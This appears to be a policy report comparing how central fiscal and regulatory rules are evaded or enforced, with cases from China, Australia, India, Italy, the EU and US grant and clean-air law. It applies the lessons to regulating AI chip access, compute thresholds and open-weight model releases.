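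The IMF warns that officials may stop watching companies that still do the government's work, and that repeated rescues encourage more reckless borrowing. It would reclassify a vehicle only after it had shown that its revenue could cover a large share of its costs. It would put failing vehicles through insolvency so that lenders bore some of the losses. That would harden the budget constraint, but it might also damage the banks that lent to them, which helps explain why Beijing has preferred swaps.

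### Australia's Loan Council

Australia tried to keep up with this kind of borrowing by widening what its limits covered. Under a 1927 agreement, which voters wrote into the constitution in 1928, the Loan Council decided how much the federal and state governments could borrow. The federal government had two votes and a casting vote, and each of the six states had one vote. With the support of two states, the federal government could tie the vote at four to four and win with its casting vote.

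The agreement covered the governments but not the authorities that ran electricity, water and transport. A state could stay within its limit while its electricity authority borrowed for a new power station. In 1936 the governments reached a "Gentlemen's Agreement" that also required authorities to get Loan Council approval to borrow more than £100,000 in a year. It had no legal force, and authorities could still borrow up to that amount without approval.

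By the early 1980s, states were also using forms of finance that didn't count as loans, such as leases and long-term credit from suppliers. An authority that borrowed A$1 billion to build a power station had to count the whole amount towards the limit. If investors built the station and leased it to the authority for 25 years, the authority recorded no borrowing, even though it had promised to pay about as much.

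The Loan Council first relaxed its control, freeing electricity authorities in 1982 from limits on borrowing within Australia. Two years later it replaced the Gentlemen's Agreement with "global limits", which covered nearly all borrowing by public authorities, government-owned companies and local councils, including leases and other unconventional finance. The Council now judged a debt by whether a public body would have to pay it, rather than by its legal form.

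State borrowing seems to have fallen later in the decade. But the federal government was also cutting its grants to the states and trying to reduce public debt generally, so the fall doesn't show how much the wider limits achieved. No study comparable to the American ones convincingly separates the effect of the limits from that of the other federal policies.

The global limits also failed to prevent large losses. The State Bank of South Australia needed a rescue in 1991 that eventually cost the state about A$3 billion, and Victoria lost heavily through a merchant bank owned by its state bank. A limit on new borrowing doesn't measure the risk a government takes by guaranteeing a bank. In 1993 the governments replaced the global limits with a system that relied more on publishing their borrowing plans and explaining large departures from them.

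### India's ceilings and Kerala's lawsuit

India has widened its limits more recently, and one of its states has challenged the change in court. Under Article 293 of the constitution, a state that still owes money to the national government (the Union) needs the Union's consent to borrow more. The Union may attach conditions to its consent, and it uses this power to set an annual borrowing ceiling for each state.

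Kerala, a state in southern India, had borrowed through companies outside its budget. One of them, the Kerala Infrastructure Investment Fund Board, builds roads, schools and hospitals, and receives part of the state's fuel and vehicle taxes. Another borrows to pay welfare pensions. In 2022 the central government decided to count such loans towards a state's borrowing limit if the state's budget would repay them.

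According to the Supreme Court of India's order in *State of Kerala versus Union of India* (2024), India's central government set Kerala's borrowing ceiling for the financial year 2023–24 at 3% of the state's projected economic output, or about 324 billion rupees. The ceiling covered loans from every source, certain loans taken by state-owned enterprises, and money the state holds in its "public account", such as employees' savings. The stated purpose of including the enterprises' loans was to stop states from bypassing the ceiling.

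Kerala sued the Union government in December 2023, according to Law and Other Things' *State of Kerala v. Union of India*. It asked for immediate permission to borrow another 262 billion rupees, about four-fifths of its borrowing ceiling for the year, to pay for pensions, subsidies and other commitments. It argued that the Union could attach conditions only to its own loans, and that the debts of state-owned enterprises did not count as the state's borrowing. The Union replied that public finance is a national matter, and that the ceiling would mean little if a state could borrow through its companies.

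The two sides also disagreed about past years. If a state exceeds its ceiling, the Union deducts the excess from a later year's allowance. For example, a state with a ceiling of 300 billion rupees a year that borrows 320 billion in the first year may borrow only 280 billion in the second. Borrowing too much therefore gives a state money earlier but not more overall. The Union calculated that Kerala had borrowed 145 billion rupees too much between 2016 and 2020. Kerala claimed that it had left some of its more recent allowance unused, and that the old excess no longer mattered.

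The court tried and failed to arrange a settlement, and on 1 April 2024 it refused Kerala's request. On a first view of the case, the judges found merit in the Union's argument that Kerala had no unused allowance after counting off-budget borrowing and deducting the earlier excess. South First's *Ceiling on net borrowing* (2024) reports that the court also considered the substantial relief the Union had already given Kerala after the judges intervened.

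The judges did not decide the main question, which was whether the wider ceiling is constitutional. No court had ever authoritatively interpreted Article 293, so they referred the case to a bench of five judges. That bench was to decide, among other things, whether the Union may count the debts of state-owned enterprises at all. After the order, states can't expect quick relief from the wider ceiling.

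It is also unclear whether the change has reduced borrowing. Kerala's complaint that it couldn't pay its bills suggests the ceiling was restrictive, but a state in a lawsuit has good reason to emphasise its difficulties. India's rule has one advantage over the Chinese approach, which is that it depends on who will repay a loan rather than on whether a local government admits to having backed it.

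### A rule that restrained Italian towns

All of these histories are limited as evidence because it is hard to know what would have happened without the borrowing rule. As *Debt restrictions and municipal indebtedness in American cities* points out, governments often adopt such rules when they are already in trouble, and national governments tend to impose them on every local government at once.

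Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016), in *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?*, found a way round this in Italy. In 1999 the national government introduced a Domestic Stability Pact for all municipalities. It limited the growth of each one's "fiscal gap":

fiscal gap = (spending − debt service) − (revenue − transfers from central government).

A town that broke the rule could lose 5% of its annual transfers. It also faced a hiring ban and a 30% cut in certain staff bonuses. Towns that complied paid less interest on loans from the central government. In 2001 the government exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 people, probably to spare them the burden.

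A town with 4,900 people should be much like one with 5,100, but Italian law also sets higher pay for mayors once a town reaches 5,000 inhabitants, and better pay may attract better mayors. Simply comparing deficits on either side of the line would therefore mix the effects of the pay and the rule.

The mayors' pay had changed at 5,000 inhabitants since the 1960s, whereas the exemption began only in 2001. Grembi and colleagues therefore measured the difference between the two groups of towns in both periods and subtracted one from the other:

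effect of relaxing the rule = (deficit below the line − deficit above it) after 2001 − (the same difference) before 2001.

As a hypothetical example, if smaller towns' deficits were €5 per person higher before the exemption and €20 higher after it, the researchers would attribute €15 to the exemption. The original €5 might come from the difference in pay.

The study covered 1,050 municipalities with between 3,500 and 7,000 inhabitants, using accounts from 1999 to 2004. Its method works only if the effect of mayors' pay stayed the same over time and towns didn't manipulate their population to gain the exemption. Both conditions seem to have held. Towns above and below 5,000 inhabitants had moved in parallel before 2001 and had reacted alike when the rule first appeared in 1999, and there was no suspicious cluster of towns just under 5,000.

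Relaxing the rule increased deficits by €17.50 per person a year in towns within 600 inhabitants of the population cutoff, or €87,500 a year for a town of 5,000. When the comparison included all towns within about 1,500 inhabitants of the cutoff, the increase was €9.50 per person. The researchers summarize the increase as about €20 per person, or 2% of a town's budget. The fiscal gap, which the rule directly targeted, grew by about 30%.

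The exempted towns responded mainly by taxing less. Their property tax rate was about 14% lower than it would otherwise have been, and their income tax surcharge about 30% lower. The estimates for spending were too imprecise to show whether it changed. Deficits rose only under mayors who could stand for re-election, which suggests that the rule had kept mayors from running deficits to please voters.

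Grembi and colleagues think it unlikely that the towns under the rule were merely hiding their deficits, because the rule also affected the tax rates that residents paid. *To what extent do fiscal spending rules affect budget composition?* cites an earlier study by Balduzzi and Grembi, who found no increase in window dressing after the pact began. However, the data come from the municipalities' own accounts, which wouldn't show a loan taken out by a company that a town owned. The study by Grembi and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that the rule reduced towns' recorded deficits, but weaker evidence that it reduced the total amount their residents may have to repay.

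Two features of the Italian system probably helped. The central government supplied much of the towns' money, so it could punish them without going to court. It seems to have done so to some extent, since only about 68% of the towns complied by the researchers' estimate, and those that did later received about €10 more per person in transfers. Italy also changed its constitution in 2001 to forbid bailouts. When the city of Taranto went bankrupt in 2006, it had to raise taxes and suspend some services and wages for months, and almost half of its debt was still unpaid six years later.

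Gregori's *Fiscal Rules and Public Spending* (2014) found that, under later versions of the pact, a single cap on total spending restrained towns less than separate caps on different kinds of spending.

### Creative accounting under the EU's deficit rule

A government can also move debt without creating a vehicle, by recording a payment in a way that the rule doesn't count. Under EU rules, member states should keep their annual deficit below 3% of GDP and their debt below 60%. If a government's accounts are straightforward, its debt should grow each year by about the size of its deficit. Economists call any difference a stock-flow adjustment:

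stock-flow adjustment = increase in debt − deficit.

If a country's deficit is 2.8% of GDP, just within the limit, but its debt grows by 4% of GDP, the adjustment is 1.2% of GDP. Part of this may have an innocent cause, such as a fall in the currency that makes the country's foreign debts more expensive. But the government may also have borrowed to put money into the national railway and recorded the payment as an investment in shares, which doesn't add to the deficit because shares are an asset. If the railway never earns a profit, the money is lost, as it would be if the government had paid a subsidy.

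In *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debt?* (2006), Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found that the EU's deficit rules had led governments to replace part of their deficits with stock-flow adjustments. The effect was especially strong for the part of the deficit caused by a weak economy. This makes sense, because a government in a recession would otherwise have to raise taxes or cut spending when doing so is especially harmful.

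The study shows why a regulator shouldn't judge a rule only by the number it limits. Anyone who compared the deficit with the growth of debt could see the hidden borrowing. The study can't show that any particular adjustment was deceptive, and it doesn't mean that the rules had no effect on real deficits.

### When debt fell and when it moved

The cases differ in what the limit counted and in what a government could expect if it borrowed too much.

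| Case | Main gap in the perimeter | Consequence of borrowing too much | What happened to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| American states | Public authorities and local governments | Courts could strike down the debt | Guaranteed debt was lower under strict limits; some borrowing moved to local governments |
| China | Financing vehicles | Often a swap into official bonds | It moved on a huge scale and kept growing |
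| Australia | Authorities, then leases and supplier credit | Depended largely on agreement between governments | It moved until the limits covered nearly all forms; it probably fell afterwards |
| India (Kerala) | State-owned companies, now covered | A lower ceiling in a later year | Not yet measured |
| Italian towns | Possibly companies owned by towns | Lower transfers and a hiring ban | Recorded deficits were lower under the rule |
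| EU member states | Purchases of assets | Warnings and possible fines | Part of it moved out of the recorded deficit |

Gaps in what a borrowing limit covers don't fully explain how much debt moved outside it. American states could use public authorities as freely as Chinese cities could use financing vehicles, but Szakaly's thesis found that hardly any borrowing shifted to the authorities. Part of the reason may be that investors regard an authority's bonds as riskier than guaranteed ones and want more interest, which gives a state a reason to borrow in its own name when it can. The thesis, using corporate bonds as a rough stand-in for authorities' bonds, puts the difference in interest rates at between 0.2 and almost 1 percentage point, or $200,000 to almost $1 million a year on a loan of $100 million. In China, lenders expected the government to rescue the vehicles, which weakened this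 deterrent to using them.

Chinese cities also had more reason to look for other ways to borrow, because they had large responsibilities and, before 2014, almost no lawful way to borrow for them. An American state could ask its voters for permission, and an Italian town could raise its property tax. But a lawful alternative works best when it is available before governments get used to borrowing off budget. By the time Beijing allowed local bonds, the vehicles already existed, and their lenders had seen the state take over such debts.

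Debt was more likely to fall where the central government could easily impose a penalty and had a credible reason to refuse a rescue, as in Italy. Extending the limits to cover more bodies also seems to help, but the evidence is weaker. Australia changed too many other policies at the same time to isolate the effect, and India's change is too recent and too contested to judge. The Italian study, which gives the best evidence that a rule can restrain borrowing, didn't measure the debts of town-owned companies.

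## What makes a central rule hold, and what carries over to AI

A borrowing limit only requires a lower government to stay below a number. Central authorities also make lower bodies carry out tasks, such as cleaning up the air or checking how a charity spends public money. Most proposals for cloud providers and those who modify models are more like these tasks, because they would require a company to test, check or report something.

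### Clean air plans and highway money

The US Clean Air Act lets each state decide how to clean up its air. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards for six pollutants, and a state must write a plan for any area that doesn't meet one of them. The state may restrict factories, traffic or anything else, as long as it can show with EPA-approved models that the plan will work.

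EPA doesn't punish a state for having dirty air. McCarthy (1997), in *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations*, explains that sanctions follow only if a state fails to submit an acceptable plan or to carry it out. The state then has time to correct the fault:

- After 18 months, a company that builds or enlarges a major plant in the area must arrange cuts in pollution of at least twice what the plant will add. A plant that emits 100 tonnes a year needs cuts of 200 tonnes.
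- After 24 months, the federal government can also withhold many highway grants, though not those for safety or public transport.
- If the plan itself is missing or inadequate, EPA must also write a federal plan for the area within two years.

Between 1990 and October 1997, EPA started this clock 855 times but imposed sanctions only 14 times (1.6%). It withheld highway money from only two small areas, in Montana and Missouri. Six of the 14 sanctions took effect while a government shutdown had closed EPA, and ended when it reopened. States generally produced an acceptable plan in time, so the threat seems to work. But McCarthy didn't count improvements in the air, only plans, and some states would probably have finished theirs without the threat.

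The highway penalty was also fairly mild, because a state that corrected its plan within four years could generally still collect the withheld money. State officials who wanted a clean-air law could use the threat to persuade their own legislature.

Some states have still let the deadlines pass. EPA's *Status of Active Sanction Clocks under the Clean Air Act* (2026) lists seven findings for which sanctions were in force on 22 May 2026. Two concern Hayden, Arizona, where the state's faulty rules include the limits on a smelter. The highway sanction there was due in December 2022. In 20 other entries, EPA had suspended or postponed the sanctions, usually because the state had submitted a better rule or the area now met the standard.

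EPA has rarely taken over a state's planning. In 1994 it wrote a plan for six California counties, but only after a federal court ordered it to. Many industries considered the measures draconian. The plan took effect on 14 February 1995, and Congress cancelled it 55 days later. The highway sanction has lasted longer, probably because it is less drastic.

### What Washington cannot order a state to do

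The Clean Air Act relies on money and the threat of a federal takeover because the US Constitution doesn't let Congress order a state to regulate. The Supreme Court held this in *New York v. United States* (1992). In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it added that Congress couldn't make local sheriffs check the backgrounds of gun buyers.

Congress may attach conditions to the money it offers states, within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court barred Congress from threatening to withhold all Medicaid money from states that refused to expand that health programme. Courts have accepted the clean-air sanctions. A federal appeals court upheld those against California, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1982). A judge also suspended Pennsylvania's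 highway money after its legislature blocked spending on an emissions programme the state had already adopted.

These limits protect states, not companies, so Congress can order an American cloud provider to check its customers without offering it anything in return. It would need the states' consent only if it wanted state officials to enforce the rule. American law has much less direct force abroad, where the supply of chips serves as the inducement that highway money was for the states.

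### EU directives and slow fines

An EU directive sets a result that member states must achieve and leaves them to write it into national law, usually within two years. If a country doesn't, the European Commission can send a formal letter, then a second warning, and then take the country to the Court of Justice under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. If the country loses and still doesn't comply, the Commission can return to the Court under Article 260 and ask for a fine. If the country never reported a law that puts the directive into effect, the Commission can ask for a fine the first time it goes to the Court.

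The European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024) finds that countries and the Commission resolved 96.6% of cases from 2012 to 2023 before the Commission proposed a fine. Three-quarters of the 7,653 cases that closed in that period ended at the first letter.

Belgium needed more pressure. It missed the deadline of 1 January 2016 for a directive on cheaper broadband networks, and in 2017 the Commission proposed this daily fine:

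flat rate × severity × duration × ability to pay = €680 × 9 × 1.8 × 4.96 ≈ €54,600.

The severity factor can range from 1 to 20, and the duration factor rises by 0.1 for each month of delay, up to 3. As Belgium reported more of the required laws, the Commission lowered the severity factor to 1. In July 2019 the Court imposed a penalty of €5,000 a day, and Belgium complied 106 days later, almost four years late.

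The fines work less well when compliance is expensive than when a country only has to finish writing its laws, as Belgium did. By the end of 2023 the Court had fined countries in 47 cases. In 31 the country complied, on average 1.3 years after the fine, with fines totalling €259 million. In the other 16 the breach continued, although the fines had reached €1.4 billion. Italy had paid about €262 million over illegal landfill sites, and that case was still open after nine years. The Commission explains that such judgments cover many separate breaches, some of which require new infrastructure.

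An AI company that only has to file a report is in a position like Belgium's. A company that would have to withdraw its best product may prefer to pay a fine, as Italy did, unless the fine exceeds what the product earns.

### Making a recipient watch the next one

Of these mechanisms, the American rule on grants is the closest to a duty on cloud providers or chip sellers. When a federal agency gives a state money that the state passes on to a charity, the agency has a direct legal relationship only with the state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grant Pass-Through Entity Oversight of Subrecipients* (2026). The state has to supervise the charity.

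eCFR's *Requirements for pass-through entities* gives the text of the rule, section 200.332 of the federal grant regulations. The state must check that the government hasn't barred the charity from receiving federal money, and must assess the risk of fraud. It must write the federal conditions into the agreement, along with a right to see the charity's records. It then has to monitor the work, make sure that the charity undergoes any required audit and see that it corrects problems. Any organisation other than a federal agency needs an audit if it spends at least $1 million of federal money in a year.

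Many recipients do this poorly. *Grants Management* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, analysed 3,680 audit findings from 2022 to 2024 about recipients that pass money on. In 36% of them, the main fault was incomplete reporting of these payments, weak monitoring or a failure to check who was eligible. This is a share of findings, so it doesn't show what share of recipients broke the rule. Auditors blamed at least 46.5% of the monitoring failures on weak internal controls and at least 6.4% on ignorance of the rules, so more guidance alone probably wouldn't solve the problem.

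In Mississippi the supervisor itself was corrupt. The state's human services department passed federal welfare money to non-profits, and its former director pleaded guilty to charges over the spending. GAO reports that the state auditor found people linked to the programme had potentially misused more than $77 million. The investigation began with a tip from a former employee, according to Our Tupelo's *Feds ask Mississippi to repay $101 million in misspent welfare money*.

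The federal government announced a penalty of nearly $101 million in December 2024, more than five years after the last of the spending. Magnolia Tribune's *MDHS challenges federal penalty over misused TANF funds* (2025) shows that $52.8 million of this concerned a single non-profit. One recipient had refused to hand over its documents, so the state had to sue for them. Corder's *Mississippi put on notice of possible penalty over misspent welfare funds* (2026) reports that the federal government withdrew its notice in April 2025 to give the state time to get them, and had still not set a new penalty by January 2026.

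A duty to supervise others therefore needs a check on the supervisor. The problem could be worse for a cloud provider, because it earns money from the customers it is supposed to question.

### Five conditions for success

Together with the histories of borrowing, these cases suggest five conditions that help a central rule hold. The cases are not a random sample, and the conditions often occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

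A central rule has to cover the bodies that can act on someone else's behalf. Chinese cities borrowed through companies that the limit didn't count. The American grant rule has a smaller gap, because the state decides whether a partner is a "subrecipient" or a contractor, and the rule's monitoring duties apply only to subrecipients.

Everyone also has to use the same accounting methods. States can't choose a method that makes their predicted air quality look better, because EPA approves the models. Records of grants are less reliable. GAO reviewed about six million records of onward payments and found that about a quarter may be duplicates.

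A central rule needs someone independent to check compliance. Besides what governments tell it, the European Commission hears from citizens, businesses and interest groups, who sent it almost 43,000 complaints between 2012 and 2023. In Mississippi, an employee and the state auditor exposed a fraud that the normal chain of supervision had missed.

The centre must be willing to use its sanction, which is easier if the sanction is moderate and officials can justify it. In January 2026 the Trump administration tried to freeze $10 billion of social funding for five states. CNN's *Trump administration ends attempt to freeze $10B in federal funds* (2026) reports that a judge halted the freeze within days and the administration later gave up. The federal Medicaid agency has had more success against Minnesota. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026) reports that the agency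 held back $549.7 million and that a court refused to block the first pause. In November the agency refused to pay $112.8 million of this, after finding faults in 78 of 330 sampled claims, and released another $131 million. Minnesota argues in its lawsuit, among other things, that the pauses violate the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

Finally, the lower body has to need something that the centre can withhold. The federal government could deduct a penalty from the about $86.5 million in welfare money that Mississippi receives each year, and the state would have to replace that amount from its own budget. The landfill fines cost Italy money but didn't deprive it of anything it needed.

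### How the AI rules measure up

Other authors have drawn on banking and aircraft certification. Applying these five conditions to AI is this report's inference from the cases, not a finding of the researchers who studied them.

| Condition | What the AI rules offer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A wide perimeter | The November 2026 chip rule covers tenants by their ultimate parent and adds up linked data centres | It omits large tenants without links to the listed countries; the EU doesn't add up the work of successive modifiers |
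| One set of accounts | The EU counts a modifier's compute against a one-third threshold | California counts operations differently, and the chip rule counts capacity |
| An independent monitor | The EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself | It may never hear of a modified model; chip suppliers investigate their own customers |
| A sanction the centre will use | EU fines and market restrictions; loss of future American chips | The EU's powers date from August 2026 and the chip rule from November |
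| Something the downstream actor needs | New chips, rented computing power, access to a closed model and its updates | A person with a downloaded model and a few chips may need none of these |

The chip rule has the widest scope. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it has no exemption for foreign-made equipment with only a small American component, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by assembling the servers abroad. But its exact limits are still unclear, because Jones Day reads the licence requirement as also covering tenants owned or controlled by people in the listed countries.

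The chip rule also resembles the grant rule, because the supplier has to pass the conditions on and keep evidence about the next company in the chain. But the grant rule adds a right to see that company's records and requires an audit for larger recipients. BIS could require both before a supplier ships a large order. That would help with operators that give false answers, though Mississippi's lawsuit suggests that a right to see records isn't always enough.

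The one-third threshold needs a second measure to check it against, just as the EU's deficit rule could be checked against the growth of debt. A regulator could compare a model's declared compute with its test results. If the model did far better than others with similar declared compute, the regulator could ask whether its developer had left out earlier training or distilled a stronger model. Better algorithms can produce the same gap, so the gap would not prove evasion.

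Access to chips is probably the strongest lever, because an operator needs new ones every few years. Model updates are a weaker lever. A company that sells a product built on a closed model would suffer if the developer cut it off, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't withhold the next version from a particular modifier.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Central authorities have few subordinate governments to oversee, with 50 states in the United States and 27 members in the EU. Even so, the European Commission missed its one-year target in 72% of cases about unreported national laws in 2023. If only 1% of the roughly 900,000 models on Hugging Face were modifications that a regulator needed to examine, the regulator would have 9,000 cases, about as many as the Commission opened against member states in twelve years.

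Governments are also easy to find. When a country misses the deadline to report a law, the Commission can open a case automatically, and it did so 5,902 times between 2012 and 2023. It could spot missing reports because it had a list of everyone who owed one. No such list exists for those who modify AI models, so a regulator that received no report couldn't tell whether someone had broken the law or had never changed a model.

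American states can't move away, and the UK took years of negotiation to leave the EU. Someone who modifies a model can publish it under another name, or close a company and open a new one abroad. An ultimate-parent test helps against a large firm that sets up subsidiaries, but not against an individual with no parent company. Many governments that break central rules still want good relations with the centre, whereas a criminal who removes a model's safeguards has no such relationship to protect.

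The comparison fits cloud providers, chip sellers and original developers much better. They are relatively few, have assets that a government can reach, and expect to stay in business. A government can require them to keep records and threaten something they value, much as the federal government does with states under the Clean Air Act. It can also influence people who modify models through these companies, but only those who still need a chip, a rented server or a closed model.

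Even for these companies, limits have to be enforced earlier, before anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because a fine cannot bring back the copies. By contrast, a city that has borrowed too much can repay the debt, renegotiate it or default, and a state with a poor air plan can write a better one. The harm in the meantime may be serious, but the centre can still stop it from continuing.

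The Clean Air Act gives a state 18 months before the first sanction, and the European Commission's targets allow up to six and a half years for most kinds of case. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. A grace period is therefore reasonable for a late report, or for a closed model that the developer can still withdraw. Any test or licence for open weights has to come before release.
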